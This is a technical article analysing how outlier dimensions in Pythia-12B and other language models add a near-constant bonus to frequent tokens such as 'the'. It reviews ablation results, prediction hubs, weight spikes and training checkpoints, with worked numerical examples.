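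The activation test detects the part of an activation that varies between passages, so it provides little evidence about a constant bonus. The test compares only ranks, so a dimension that moves between 9.8 and 10.2 could have a correlation near 1 if these small movements follow the frequency of the predicted token. A dimension fixed at exactly 10 would have no correlation, however much it raised the score of "the". The results fit the earlier finding that Pythia's outlier dimensions are not strictly constant.

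The weight test addresses the hypothesis more directly, since weights are the same in every passage. But it counts all tokens equally, and the 100 most common ones make up only 0.2% of Pythia's vocabulary. A dimension could have huge weights for those 100 tokens and still have a correlation close to 0 if its weights for the other 50,588 showed no pattern. A strong correlation requires the weights to rise or fall with frequency over much of the vocabulary. If the outlier dimensions have such weights, removing these dimensions should affect moderately common words as well as "the" and the comma, which would help explain why the slope between predictions and frequency fell so far in Pythia.

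### Why some correlations are negative

Macocco and colleagues infer from the weight test that the outlier dimensions favour common tokens because these tokens have higher weights in those dimensions. This explanation fits only the dimensions where weight correlates positively with token frequency. Where the correlation is negative, common tokens have lower weights, and whether the dimension favours them depends on the sign of its activation.

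If the outlier activation in the invented example were −10 instead of 10, and the weights of "the" and "States" were −0.5 and −0.1 instead of 0.5 and 0.1, the dimension would still add 5 to the score of "the" (−10 × −0.5) and 1 to the score of "States" (−10 × −0.1), even though "the" would now have the lower weight. If only the weights became negative and the activation stayed at 10, the contributions would be −5 and −1, and the dimension would put "the" 4 points behind "States".

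So a dimension favours common tokens if its usual activation and its weight correlation have the same sign, and works against them if the signs differ. The sign of an activation is arbitrary, because reversing it along with the signs of all the weights in its column leaves every logit unchanged. A mechanism that favours common tokens should therefore include strong correlations of both signs.

The correlations would also have both signs if half the outlier dimensions favoured common tokens and the other half worked against them. The preprint plots the correlations without the sign of each dimension's activation, so the plots can't rule this out. Adding up the actual contributions rules it out, because opposing dimensions would cancel.

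### Word frequency outside the outlier dimensions

Many of the remaining dimensions also correlate strongly with frequency, and Macocco and colleagues did not ablate them. Most of the correlations can still cluster near 0, because Pythia has 5,084 remaining dimensions. If only 2% of them correlated strongly with frequency, that would be about 100 dimensions, nearly three times as many as the 36 outlier dimensions.

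There is a mathematical reason to expect information about frequency in the unembedding matrix of any such model. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, derive it from the softmax formula. Taking the logarithm of a token's probability gives its logit minus a term that is the same for all tokens. Averaged over many passages, this becomes

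$$\overline{\log p_t} = \sum_{i \in D} \bar c_i\, u_{ti} - B$$

where the bars denote averages and $B$ is the average of the shared term. A token to which the model usually gives a high probability must therefore have a row that lines up well with the vector of average activations $\bar c$. In that sum, a dimension with a large average activation turns a small difference in weight into a large difference in probability, so the outlier dimensions would be an efficient place to store frequency. The formula doesn't require a model to store it there, since thousands of small terms could add up to the same total.

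Cho and colleagues get from this formula to a token's average probability by replacing the average of the logarithms with the logarithm of the average. They describe this approximation as precise when the logits are concentrated, but it is poor for a token whose probability varies widely. If "the" has a probability of 0.9 in one passage and 0.0001 in another, the logarithm of the average is −0.8 and the average of the logarithms is −4.7.

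Even so, the relationship held well in practice. Cho and colleagues ran 8,192 text samples through several models, recorded each token's average probability and used a linear formula to predict the logarithm of that probability from the token's row in the unembedding matrix. The formula explained 86% of the variation in Pythia-2.8B, a smaller relative of Pythia-12B, and 88% to 89% in GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-2. It explained almost nothing when they replaced the probabilities with random numbers. Only a few dimensions correlated strongly with average probability, similar to the result of the weight test in Pythia-12B.

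Cho and colleagues also tested whether these weights make tokens likely. They edited the row of a chosen token, mostly in the dimensions most strongly linked to probability, to make the token up to 20 times more or less likely on average. The result typically missed the target by a factor of 1.2 in the smallest GPT-2, 1.4 in GPT-J and 1.9 in the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2, compared with a factor of 3 without an edit. A small set of weights can therefore control a token's average probability. But they chose the dimensions by their link to probability, not by the size of their activations, so these may not be outlier dimensions. A simple check would be to compare them with the outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B.

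Testing dimensions one at a time can also miss information that many dimensions share. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead tested directions, each a fixed mixture of dimensions. They first calculated a vector that would make a model predict roughly the token frequencies in the RedPajama corpus. They then found the directions using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. They removed one direction at a time from the vector and measured the change in the logits of the 100 most common tokens.

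The directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies most and least produced the largest changes, but they had much less effect on rare or randomly chosen tokens. Wu and colleagues found this in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All three are close relatives of models in which Macocco and colleagues found outlier dimensions that favour common tokens. The two results could describe the same effect if the directions lie mostly along the outlier dimensions, but Wu and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure that overlap. It also uses a vector reconstructed from frequencies instead of the activations that occur when a model processes text.

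### Five points from 36 dimensions

Macocco and colleagues took the passages where the model predicted an outlier-favoured token and split that token's logit between the outlier dimensions and the rest. For Pythia, these tokens are "the", "a" and "D". The 36 outlier dimensions consistently added around 5 points, which multiplies the token's odds by about 150 relative to a token to which they add nothing. The other 5,084 dimensions together added a comparable amount, but their contribution varied more from passage to passage.

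Per dimension, the outliers contributed about 140 times as much as the rest. Large activations explain only part of this, since Pythia's outlier activations are about seven times as large as ordinary ones by the rough estimate given earlier. The remaining factor of 20 must come from the weights, either because they are larger for these tokens or because their signs match those of the activations, making most of the 36 terms positive. Many of the other 5,084 terms presumably cancel, so their total can be small even if individual terms are large. The similar totals therefore don't mean that the two sets of dimensions have the same influence on the prediction.

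In Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen, the outlier dimensions also contributed at least as much to the logits of the tokens they favour as all the other dimensions combined. This was true even in Llama, which has only 12 outlier dimensions and 4,084 others, and in Mistral, where ablation had the weakest effects of the five models.

Part of Pythia's contribution is the same in every passage by construction. LayerNorm, its final normalisation, ends by adding a learned constant $\beta_i$ to each dimension. If $z_i$ is the activation after centring and scaling but before the learned weight $\gamma_i$ and the constant, then $c_i = \gamma_i z_i + \beta_i$, and the outlier contribution is

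$$\sum_{i \in O} c_i u_{ti} = \sum_{i \in O} \gamma_i z_i u_{ti} + \sum_{i \in O} \beta_i u_{ti}$$

The second sum depends on the token but not on the text. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses the corresponding sum over all dimensions as an indicator of how probable each token is in GPT-2. The first sum can also contain a constant part, because $z_i$ may stay near the same value in most passages. Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen use RMSNorm, which adds no constant, so any fixed bonus in those models must come from activations that vary little between passages. Macocco and colleagues don't report how much of Pythia's 5 points comes from $\beta$.

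### Negative contributions in OLMo-2

In OLMo-2, both contributions to the favoured tokens were negative, and that of the outlier dimensions was the larger in size. This looks like the opposite of Pythia, as if the outlier dimensions suppressed the very tokens they are supposed to favour. But, as mentioned earlier, adding the same number $k$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The factor $e^k$ cancels:

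$$\frac{e^{\text{logit}_t + k}}{\sum_s e^{\text{logit}_s + k}} = \frac{e^k\, e^{\text{logit}_t}}{e^k \sum_s e^{\text{logit}_s}} = p_t$$

Wu and colleagues put the same fact another way by rearranging the softmax formula:

$$\text{logit}_t = \log p_t + \log \sum_s e^{\text{logit}_s}$$

The last term is the same for all tokens in a given passage, so it can make every logit positive or every logit negative without changing which token is most probable, or by how much.

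The outlier and remaining contributions can both be negative without changing the prediction. If we subtract 1.2 from both tokens' weights in the outlier dimension of the invented example, and 3 from their weights in the second dimension, the row for "the" becomes (−0.7, −2, 0) and the row for "States" becomes (−1.1, −3, 3). With the same activations as before, the outlier contributions are −7 for "the" and −11 for "States", and the remaining contributions are −2 and −1.5. The logits are therefore −9 and −12.5, so "the" still leads by 3.5 points and has a probability of 0.97. It wins because the outlier dimension lowers its logit by 4 points less than that of "States".

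OLMo-2 follows this pattern. Its outlier contributions are negative for both common and less common tokens, but they are closer to 0 for the tokens that the outliers favour, so those tokens gain relative to the others.

This also limits what Pythia's 5 points can tell us. If the outlier dimensions added 4 points to the average token as well, "the" would gain only 1 point from them. The experiment that kept only the outlier dimensions showed that "the" often ranks first among all tokens, but not by what margin. One remedy is to subtract from each weight the average weight of all tokens in that dimension, so that the contribution becomes

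$$\sum_{i \in O} c_i (u_{ti} - \bar u_i)$$

where $\bar u_i$ is that average. This measures how much the outlier dimensions add to a token beyond what they add to the average token, and a shift shared by the whole vocabulary drops out. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* considers the same kind of centring for GPT-2. Macocco and colleagues used the original weights, so a direct comparison with a rival token in the same passage is more informative than the figure of 5 alone.

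Macocco and colleagues measured the 5-point average only in passages where Pythia predicted a favoured token. A token is more likely to be predicted where the contributions to its score happen to be high, so the average could be lower in other passages, or even negative where "the" would be wrong. Passages where Pythia predicts a rarer word, such as "States", can be used to check this and to compare "the" with a competing word.

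## How Pythia-12B still predicts "States"

An outlier dimension has an extreme value on at least half of all inputs, but "the" is the right next token in at most 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages. In most of the other passages, a bonus for "the" favours the wrong token. Pythia-12B still predicts 7,504 different tokens and is right 43% of the time, so something must counteract the bonus when a rarer token fits.

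Macocco and colleagues considered two explanations. In the first, the outlier dimensions raise the score of "the" in contexts where it fits and lower it elsewhere. The definition of an outlier dimension allows this, because it requires an extreme value on only half of the inputs. In the second, the outlier dimensions raise the score of "the" in every context, and the remaining dimensions outweigh them whenever a rarer token fits better.

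The first explanation requires the outlier dimensions to contain information about whether a common word is likely to come next. Under the second, they can stay almost the same from passage to passage, and only the other dimensions have to vary with the text.

### When a rarer token wins

Let $o_t$ be the logit contribution of the outlier dimensions to token $t$, and $r_t$ that of the remaining dimensions. A rarer token $w$ beats a frequent token $f$ if its logit is higher:

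$$o_w + r_w > o_f + r_f \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r_w - r_f > o_f - o_w$$

The lead of the rarer token $w$ from the remaining dimensions must exceed the frequent token's lead from the outlier dimensions. To be the model's top prediction, $w$ must meet this condition against every other token in the vocabulary, not only against "the".

In the first context of the invented example, the outlier activation was 10, the two ordinary activations were 1 and 0.5, and "the" scored 6 while "States" scored 2.5. Now suppose the text ends in "the United" and the ordinary activations are 1 and 3. The outlier activation and all the weights stay the same.

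| Token | Outlier contribution | Remaining contribution | Logit | Probability of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 | 6 | 0.02 |
| "States" | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 1 × 0 + 3 × 3 = 9 | 10 | 0.98 |

"States" scores 10 and "the" scores 6, although the outlier dimension still favours "the" by 4 points. The remaining dimensions favour "States" by 8, compared with only 0.5 in the first context. With the other activations unchanged, "States" scores higher than "the" when the last activation exceeds 5/3 (about 1.67).

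The first explanation could produce the same prediction. If the ordinary activations stayed at 1 and 0.5 but the outlier activation changed to −10, "the" would score −5 + 1 = −4 and "States" would score −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so "States" would again be more probable than "the". To tell the explanations apart, one has to split the logits into their outlier and ordinary parts in passages where a real model predicts a rarer word.

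### The test with outlier-neutral tokens

Macocco and colleagues looked for outlier-neutral tokens, which a model predicts equally often with and without its outlier dimensions. They considered only tokens that the intact model predicted at least 10 times, and sampled up to 10 outlier-neutral tokens per model. The ones for Pythia include "States", "before", "period", "command" and "bridge". Only one token qualified in Qwen, so they accepted any token whose count without the outlier dimensions was between 0.9 and 1.1 times its original count.

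The rule compares totals, so a token could lose some passages, gain the same number of others and still qualify. (The caption of the preprint's token list seems to describe a stricter rule, under which the model must predict the token from the same passages before and after the ablation. The main text and the appendix both use the totals.)

The researchers then took every passage in which the intact model predicted one of these tokens, whether or not the prediction was correct. For each passage, they calculated how much the outlier dimensions contributed to the neutral token and to an outlier-favoured token such as "the", and how much the remaining dimensions contributed to the same two tokens. If the first explanation were right, the outlier contribution to "the" would be negative in these passages.

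It was strongly positive in every passage where Pythia predicted "States". The outlier dimensions added about 5 points to the logit of "the", roughly as much as in passages where Pythia predicted a favoured token. They added only a modest amount to "States". The remaining dimensions added more than enough to "States" to make up the difference.

For the other neutral tokens, Macocco and colleagues averaged the contributions over all the favoured tokens and all passages in which the model predicted the neutral token. In Pythia, Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen, the outlier dimensions contributed more to the favoured tokens than to the neutral ones, and the remaining dimensions did the opposite. OLMo's outlier contributions are negative, but this makes no difference because the override condition depends only on the gap between two tokens. In OPT and Gemma, the outlier contributions were close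 to 0 for both groups, so there was hardly any bonus to override. StableLM has no outlier-favoured tokens, so the comparison was impossible.

### What the choice of passages settles in advance

Part of this result follows arithmetically from the choice of passages, because the researchers selected ones in which the model ranked the neutral token first. If the outlier dimensions favour "the" in such a passage, the remaining dimensions must favour the neutral token by a larger margin. Only the contribution of the outlier dimensions was left open by this selection. It could have favoured "States" over "the", but it did not.

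The choice of neutral tokens also makes the test less demanding than it looks. If the model predicted a token in some passages only because the outlier dimensions had lowered the score of "the", removing those dimensions would make it predict "the" there instead. The token's count would then fall, and it would not qualify as neutral unless it gained as many passages elsewhere. The selection therefore tends to exclude the tokens for which the first explanation would matter most.

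It also tends to exclude tokens that often lose narrowly to "the", because removing the outlier dimensions raises their counts. For many of the tokens left, the context gives strong clues. "States" usually follows "United", "York", on the lists for OLMo, Qwen and OPT, usually follows "New", and "mm", on those for Pythia and Gemma, usually follows a number. In such passages the remaining dimensions can easily give the token a large lead. A rare surname after a vague opening would be a harder case. The sample is also small, with at most ten tokens per model, and the average for a token may come from as few as ten passages.

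The ablation results extend the second explanation to many more tokens. Without its outlier dimensions, Pythia predicted 11,116 distinct tokens instead of 7,504, so at least 3,612 tokens were the top prediction in some passage only after the ablation. In those passages, the remaining dimensions favoured one token but the full model predicted another, so the outlier dimensions must have added more to the logit of that other token. In the "States" passages, the remaining dimensions outweighed the outlier dimensions instead. The counts don't show which tokens the full model predicted in the passages where the prediction changed, but the lower slope after the ablation suggests that many of them were common.

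A fuller test would include tokens that the model predicts less often after the ablation, especially words of medium frequency that the outlier dimensions are not supposed to favour. If the outlier dimensions lowered the score of "the" in the passages where the ablated model stops predicting those words, both explanations would be partly right.

### How constant the bonus is

Macocco and colleagues conclude from the neutral-token test that the outlier dimensions act like a constant term that favours common tokens, while the other dimensions adjust for context. The outlier dimensions would then resemble a bias parameter, a fixed number that a model adds whatever the input.

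There is a statistical reason why such a term would be useful. For a token $t$ and a passage $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(t \mid x) = \log p(t) + \log \frac{p(x \mid t)}{p(x)}$$

The first term on the right depends only on how common the token is. The second measures how much more often this passage occurs before $t$ than before tokens in general. If the outlier dimensions supplied the first term and the remaining dimensions supplied the second, their sum would be the correct logit, up to an added constant that is the same for all tokens.

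The bonus is a plausible size for this purpose. A 5-point lead for "the" would be right over a token about 150 times rarer. "The" is the correct answer in between 1,875 and 3,750 of the 50,000 passages, so such a token would be correct in 12 to 25, which is within the range possible for neutral tokens. "States" also gets a small bonus from the outlier dimensions, so they put it less than 5 points behind "the", which would suit a somewhat more common word. The outlier dimensions cannot be the only ones that account for word frequency, however, because many of the remaining dimensions also correlate with it.

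The outlier dimensions' average contribution to "the" is around 5 both in passages where Pythia predicts "the" and in passages where it predicts "States". This is the best evidence that the bonus is nearly constant. If it varied widely, the two averages would differ, because Pythia should tend to predict "the" where the bonus is high and "States" where it is low.

The outlier dimensions are not strictly constant, though. When Macocco and colleagues kept only these dimensions, "the" came first in 30.5% of passages. In the other 69.5%, some other token received a larger outlier contribution, so the ranking these dimensions produce varies between passages, although the bonus for "the" may be fairly steady.

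The two original explanations omit an intermediate one, in which the bonus is always positive but larger where a common word fits. Suppose the outlier dimensions added 6 points to "the" in suitable passages and 4 in unsuitable ones, and a fixed amount to "States" in both. The odds of "the" against "States" would then differ between the two kinds of passage by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. Even a half-point difference would change the odds by a factor of 1.6, and two averages that are both "around 5" cannot rule that out.

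The distribution of $o_f - o_w$ over all 50,000 passages, regardless of which token the model predicted, would settle the matter. If its spread were small compared with that of $r_w - r_f$, nearly all the response to context would come from the remaining dimensions. Macocco and colleagues found that the remaining contributions to Pythia's favoured tokens varied more than the outlier contributions, which is some evidence for this, but they measured this only in passages where the model predicted a favoured token.

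All of these passages also come from Wikipedia. A bonus could be nearly constant across encyclopedia articles but differ in novels or computer code, where other tokens are common.

### Prediction hubs

Macocco and Baroni had looked at several kinds of text in a related study with Beatrix Nielsen, *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*. The study starts from a known problem with data in many dimensions. A few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others, often for no meaningful reason.

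The usual cause is concentration of distances. With enough dimensions, all points can be almost equally far from one another. The paper illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points drawn from a bell curve. In 300 dimensions, most were around 25 and none was below 20. A point slightly closer to the centre than the others then becomes the nearest neighbour of many points, although it isn't close to any of them. The researchers call such points nuisance hubs.

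A language model also compares points in a space with thousands of dimensions when it multiplies the last-layer activations by the unembedding matrix. To study this comparison, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni defined the distance between a context $x$ and a token $y$ as $1 - p(y \mid x)$. A context's ten nearest tokens are therefore the ten to which the model assigns the highest probability.

They proved that this distance does not concentrate as the number of dimensions grows, unless the model's probabilities become uniform in every context. Distances can concentrate only if their variance, divided by the square of their mean, goes to zero. For a vocabulary of $v$ tokens, the probabilities add up to 1, so the mean distance is always $1 - 1/v$, however many dimensions there are. The variance is

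$$\text{Var}[d] = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{v}\sum_{j=1}^{v}\left(p(y_j \mid x) - \frac{1}{v}\right)^2\right]$$

Each squared term measures how far a token's probability is from $1/v$, the value it would have if all tokens were equally likely. The expression can therefore go to zero only if the predictions become nearly uniform over the vocabulary, which is the opposite of what training is meant to produce.

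The proof concerns what happens as dimensions are added to a model with a fixed vocabulary, but the ratio remains small. Because nearly all tokens have a probability close to 0, and so a distance close to 1, the ratio can never exceed $1/(v-1)$, or about 0.00002 for 50,000 tokens. The measured distances are more informative about real models. In all five models the researchers tested, these distances spread down to zero.

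The theorem rules out only hubs caused by concentration. To look for other kinds, the researchers took 50,000 contexts of 20 words each from WikiText-103, Bookcorpus (a collection of books) and Pile10k (a sample of Pythia's training data). They counted how often each token was among a model's ten most probable continuations, and called it a hub if this happened at least 100 times. The models were Pythia-6.9B, OPT-6.7B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

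Each model had roughly 500 hubs on each corpus. The Pythia figures below come from the February 2025 preprint, except the share of top-ten places, which follows from the number of hubs and their average count.

| Corpus | Hubs | Contexts with the most frequent hub in the top ten | Share of top-ten places held by hubs | Accuracy when predicting a hub | Accuracy when predicting another token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
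| WikiText-103 | 547 | 15,029 | 67% | 38% | 30% |
| Pile10k | 540 | 11,715 | 65% | 39% | 28% |
| Bookcorpus | 500 | 17,246 | 83% | 32% | 23% |

About 1% of Pythia's vocabulary thus filled between 65% and 83% of the places. The leading hubs were line breaks, commas and words such as "the", "and" and "in", and they were much the same in all five models. In every model and on every corpus, top predictions were right more often when they were hubs than when they were other tokens. This distinguishes these hubs from nuisance hubs, which would be poor guesses, but it doesn't prove that favouring hubs improves accuracy, because frequent words may be easier to predict.

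The hubs that are frequent tokens appear when the model compares tokens with a context. Comparing the rows of the unembedding matrix with each other by straight-line distance also produces hubs, but in Pythia these are odd tokens, such as a line break followed by 39 spaces, and how often they appear as nearest neighbours does not correlate with word frequency.

### Why the hubs are context-informed

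The term "context-informed" refers to how the hubs change with the type of text. For every model, a hub's count had a rank correlation of at least 0.63 with the token's frequency in the corpus that supplied the contexts. For Pythia on Pile10k, the correlation was 0.71, but it was only 0.25 between the same counts and token frequencies from Bookcorpus. Training-data frequencies, which were available for Pythia and OLMo, also matched the counts less closely than frequencies from the corpus that supplied the contexts.

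Some of the drop from 0.71 to 0.25 is probably due to formatting. Bookcorpus contains only lower-case text, so a token such as "The" has a frequency of zero in it, however often the model gives that token a high probability in Pile10k. Comparing only tokens that occur in both corpora would better show how far the hubs adapt to content and style.

Even so, a single fixed list of bonuses can't easily explain the hubs. It can keep common tokens near the top, but something else must adjust their ranking to the text. The remaining dimensions could do this, as they do when Pythia predicts "States", or the outlier contributions could themselves vary with the type of text. Neither study measured outlier contributions across corpora.

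Context often overrides any standing preference for a token. On WikiText-103, Pythia-6.9B's most frequent hub was among the ten most probable tokens in 30% of contexts. In the other 70%, at least ten tokens ranked above it. Any single token therefore has a high probability in only a minority of contexts, although the abstract describes the strategy as constantly assigning a high probability to frequent tokens. If Pythia-6.9B has a bonus like the one in Pythia-12B, the other dimensions often outweigh it by a wide margin.

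Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni note that they have no causal account of how the hubs arise. Outlier dimensions are an obvious candidate in Pythia, Llama, OLMo and Mistral, since a constant boost to common tokens would put them on many top-ten lists. They can hardly be the only cause, because OPT-6.7B had 539 hubs on WikiText-103, almost as many as Pythia, while the outlier contributions in the larger OPT-13B are close to 0. This comparison is indirect, since the two OPT models may differ. Removing the outlier dimensions from each model and recounting its hubs would show how many depend on the boost.

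## Which weights produce the extreme values, and when they appear in training

An outlier dimension that has nearly the same large value in every passage probably gets it from the model's weights, which stay the same when the text changes. Most of the outlier dimensions in the last layer are not outliers in earlier layers, so Macocco and colleagues looked near the output for the weights that produce the large values. They considered the matrix that computes the output of the last feed-forward network, and the learned weights $\gamma$ and constants $\beta$ of the final normalisation.

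$\gamma$ and $\beta$ are easy to inspect because they each hold one number per dimension. The matrix, known as the down-projection, is harder to inspect because 20,480 of its entries affect each dimension. Pythia-12B's feed-forward network expands each vector to 20,480 intermediate numbers, and the down-projection turns these into the 5,120 numbers that the model adds to the hidden state, so the matrix has about 105 million entries.

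### Finding the main directions of the matrix

Singular value decomposition rewrites such a matrix as a sum of simpler pieces. If $X$ is the down-projection and $a$ is the vector of intermediate numbers, then

$$X = U \Sigma V^\top \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Xa = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot a)\, u_k$$

Each piece has a pattern $v_k$, and the dot product $v_k \cdot a$ measures how well the intermediate numbers $a$ match it. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the piece. The left singular vector $u_k$, a column of $U$, has one entry per dimension of the hidden state and determines how the piece divides its output among those dimensions. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest, so the first few account for the matrix's largest effects.

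For example, suppose the hidden state has three dimensions, and the strongest piece has $\sigma_1 = 20$ and $u_1 = (0.1, 0.1, 0.99)$. If the match $v_1 \cdot a$ is 0.5, this piece adds 10 times $u_1$, or (1, 1, 9.9), to the hidden state. Most of the addition goes to the third dimension because its entry in $u_1$ is by far the largest.

Macocco and colleagues called an entry of a left singular vector a spike if it was more than three standard deviations from the vector's mean. Each of these vectors has 5,120 entries and length 1, so if its mean is near zero, its standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{5120}$, or 0.014, and a spike is an entry beyond about ±0.042. The researchers applied the same rule to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and counted how many spikes fell on outlier dimensions.

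Pythia has 36 outlier dimensions out of 5,120. If $s$ spikes were scattered at random, we would expect $s \times 36/5120$ of them to fall on outlier dimensions, or about 0.007 per spike. The last two columns of the table below follow from this formula.

| Weights in Pythia-12B | Spikes | Spikes on outlier dimensions | Expected by chance | Observed over expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down-projection, first left singular vector | 7 | 4 | 0.05 | 81 |
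| Down-projection, second left singular vector | 43 | 25 | 0.30 | 83 |
| Final normalisation, weights $\gamma$ | 52 | 16 | 0.37 | 44 |
| Final normalisation, constants $\beta$ | 39 | 20 | 0.27 | 73 |

Even the smallest overlap, 4 out of 7, would happen by chance only about once in 14 million tries. Macocco and colleagues simulated random overlaps and also found probabilities of practically zero, in Pythia and the other models. The number of spikes is less remarkable, since a vector whose 5,120 entries followed a bell curve would have about 14 spikes, twice as many as the first singular vector has.

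The second singular vector has spikes on 25 of the 36 outlier dimensions and $\beta$ has spikes on 20, so at least nine outlier dimensions have spikes in both. The result for $\beta$ is the most relevant to the idea of a standing bonus, because $\beta$ does not depend on the text. Pythia thus adds an unusually large constant to more than half of its outlier dimensions just before it computes the logits.

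No single set of weights produces the extreme values in all eight models. In Llama and OPT, only the down-projection seems to contribute, although both also have learned normalisation weights. In StableLM, the overlap is clearest in $\gamma$. Most of the others resemble Pythia, except that the RMSNorm models have no $\beta$.

### Why the overlap is not proof of a cause

A spike in $u_k$ affects the output only if the piece is active. In the three-dimensional example, a match of −0.5 instead of 0.5 would add −9.9 to the third dimension, and a match of 0 would add nothing. An extreme value is stable only if the match is strong and has the same sign in most passages. The decomposition uses only the weights, so it cannot show whether this happens when the model processes text.

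The last feed-forward network is also only one of many components that add to the hidden state. A dimension could get most of its value from an earlier layer or from attention and still have a spike in the last down-projection. Macocco and colleagues did not report how much each component contributes to each outlier activation. One could calculate this by recording each component's update before it is added to the hidden state.

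Of the 52 spikes in $\gamma$, 36 are on dimensions that are not outliers, so a spike in $\gamma$ is not enough to make a dimension an outlier. The rule also counts unusually low values as spikes, and a low $\gamma$ shrinks a dimension's values, although Macocco and colleagues describe Pythia's normalisation weights on the outlier dimensions as high.

A more direct test would be to replace the spikes with typical values and run the model again. If the outlier activations shrank to ordinary size, that would show the spikes are necessary for them. The result would still concern only the size of the activations, not their effect on the logits. OPT's outlier dimensions also overlap with spikes, but their contributions to the logits add up to almost nothing.

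### How Pythia's outlier dimensions changed during training

Pythia's developers saved 154 copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, so researchers can see when the outlier dimensions appeared. Training took 143,000 steps, each on about 2.1 million tokens of text. Macocco and colleagues identified the outlier dimensions separately at each of 15 checkpoints. The table shows ten of them. The third column gives the number of each checkpoint's outlier dimensions that are also outliers in the finished model.

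| Step | Outlier dimensions | Also outliers at the end | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outlier dimensions removed | Points lost | Distinct tokens, full model | Distinct tokens, outlier dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% | 0.0 | 667 | 671 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 0.0 | 2,774 | 2,790 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% | −0.1 | 5,168 | 5,322 |
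| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6% | 29.4% | 0.2 | 6,071 | 6,463 |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% | 0.4 | 6,105 | 6,756 |
| 5,000 | 42 | 12 | 32.4% | 30.7% | 1.7 | 6,472 | 7,466 |
| 8,000 | 35 | 9 | 34.4% | 32.1% | 2.3 | 6,694 | 8,121 |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% | 3.3 | 6,965 | 8,878 |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% | 5.4 | 7,346 | 10,466 |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 8.7 | 7,504 | 11,116 |

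At step 500, after about 0.35% of its training, Pythia predicted only 667 different tokens. It predicted "the", "that", "and", "not", "a", "be" and "of" more often than they were the correct next token. It had only one outlier dimension then, and removing that dimension did not change the accuracy. The model therefore favoured common words before it had outlier dimensions that could cause it to do so.

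An early preference for common tokens is unsurprising, because guessing by word frequency reduces a model's errors when it can't yet use context. The model also gets the most training on these tokens. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, note that the input vectors of frequent tokens are among the first weights to settle, because training updates them so often. In four smaller Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, they found that these vectors also changed less in later training than those of rare tokens. However, Pythia uses separate matrices for reading and scoring tokens, so this doesn't show where the models stored their early preference for predicting common words.

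Outlier dimensions appeared in large numbers between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Removing them at step 3,000 lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, or about 100 of the 50,000 passages. Removing them at step 5,000 lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and raised the number of distinct predicted tokens by 15%. In the finished model, removing them raised that number by 48%.

The number of outlier dimensions is a poor guide to their effect. Between steps 5,000 and 64,000, it fell from 42 to 21, while the performance drop from removing them more than tripled. The drop clearly grew overall, though not at every checkpoint (it fell from 2.5 points at step 7,000 to 2.2 at step 12,000). The dimensions that remained must have had a larger effect on the predictions, either because their activations grew relative to the others or because their unembedding weights changed.

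Which dimensions were outliers also changed during training. Only 12 of the 42 outlier dimensions at step 5,000 are outliers in the finished model, and only 9 of the 22 at step 16,000. The set became more stable later, and 18 of the 21 at step 64,000 lasted to the end, but these make up only half of the final 36. Each overlap is still well above chance, which would give less than one shared dimension.

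Some of this turnover could come from the cut-off that defines outliers, because a dimension whose median activation is close to it can enter or leave the set after a small change. The counts don't distinguish these dimensions from those whose activations rose from ordinary to extreme values.

### Whether the outlier dimensions took over an earlier heuristic

Macocco and colleagues conclude that Pythia first learns to predict frequent words by other means and later specialises its outlier dimensions for this task, so that the other dimensions can be used mainly for context. The checkpoints support this order of events, but give less evidence that a preference for frequent words moved from one set of dimensions to another.

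The changes after step 64,000 best fit the idea that some of the preference for common words moved from the other dimensions to the outlier dimensions. Between that step and the end of training, the full model's accuracy rose by 1.9 points, while its accuracy without outlier dimensions fell by 1.4 points. Such a transfer would make the model less accurate using only the other dimensions, even as the full model improved.

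A simpler explanation, though, is that the ablated model might have lost accuracy only because the researchers removed more dimensions, 36 at the end of training compared with 21 at step 64,000. Eighteen of the final 36 were not outliers at the earlier checkpoint, so they were not removed there and could still contribute to the predictions. Removing the same 36 dimensions at both checkpoints would separate the two explanations.

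It is also possible that the outlier dimensions added to the early preference without replacing it. Many of the other dimensions in the finished model still correlate strongly with word frequency. The early preference could have been spread over hundreds of dimensions, some of which then grew large enough to pass the threshold for outliers. This would also explain why the set of outliers changed so much. If the preference had moved entirely to a specialised group, we would expect the set to be more stable once that group had formed.

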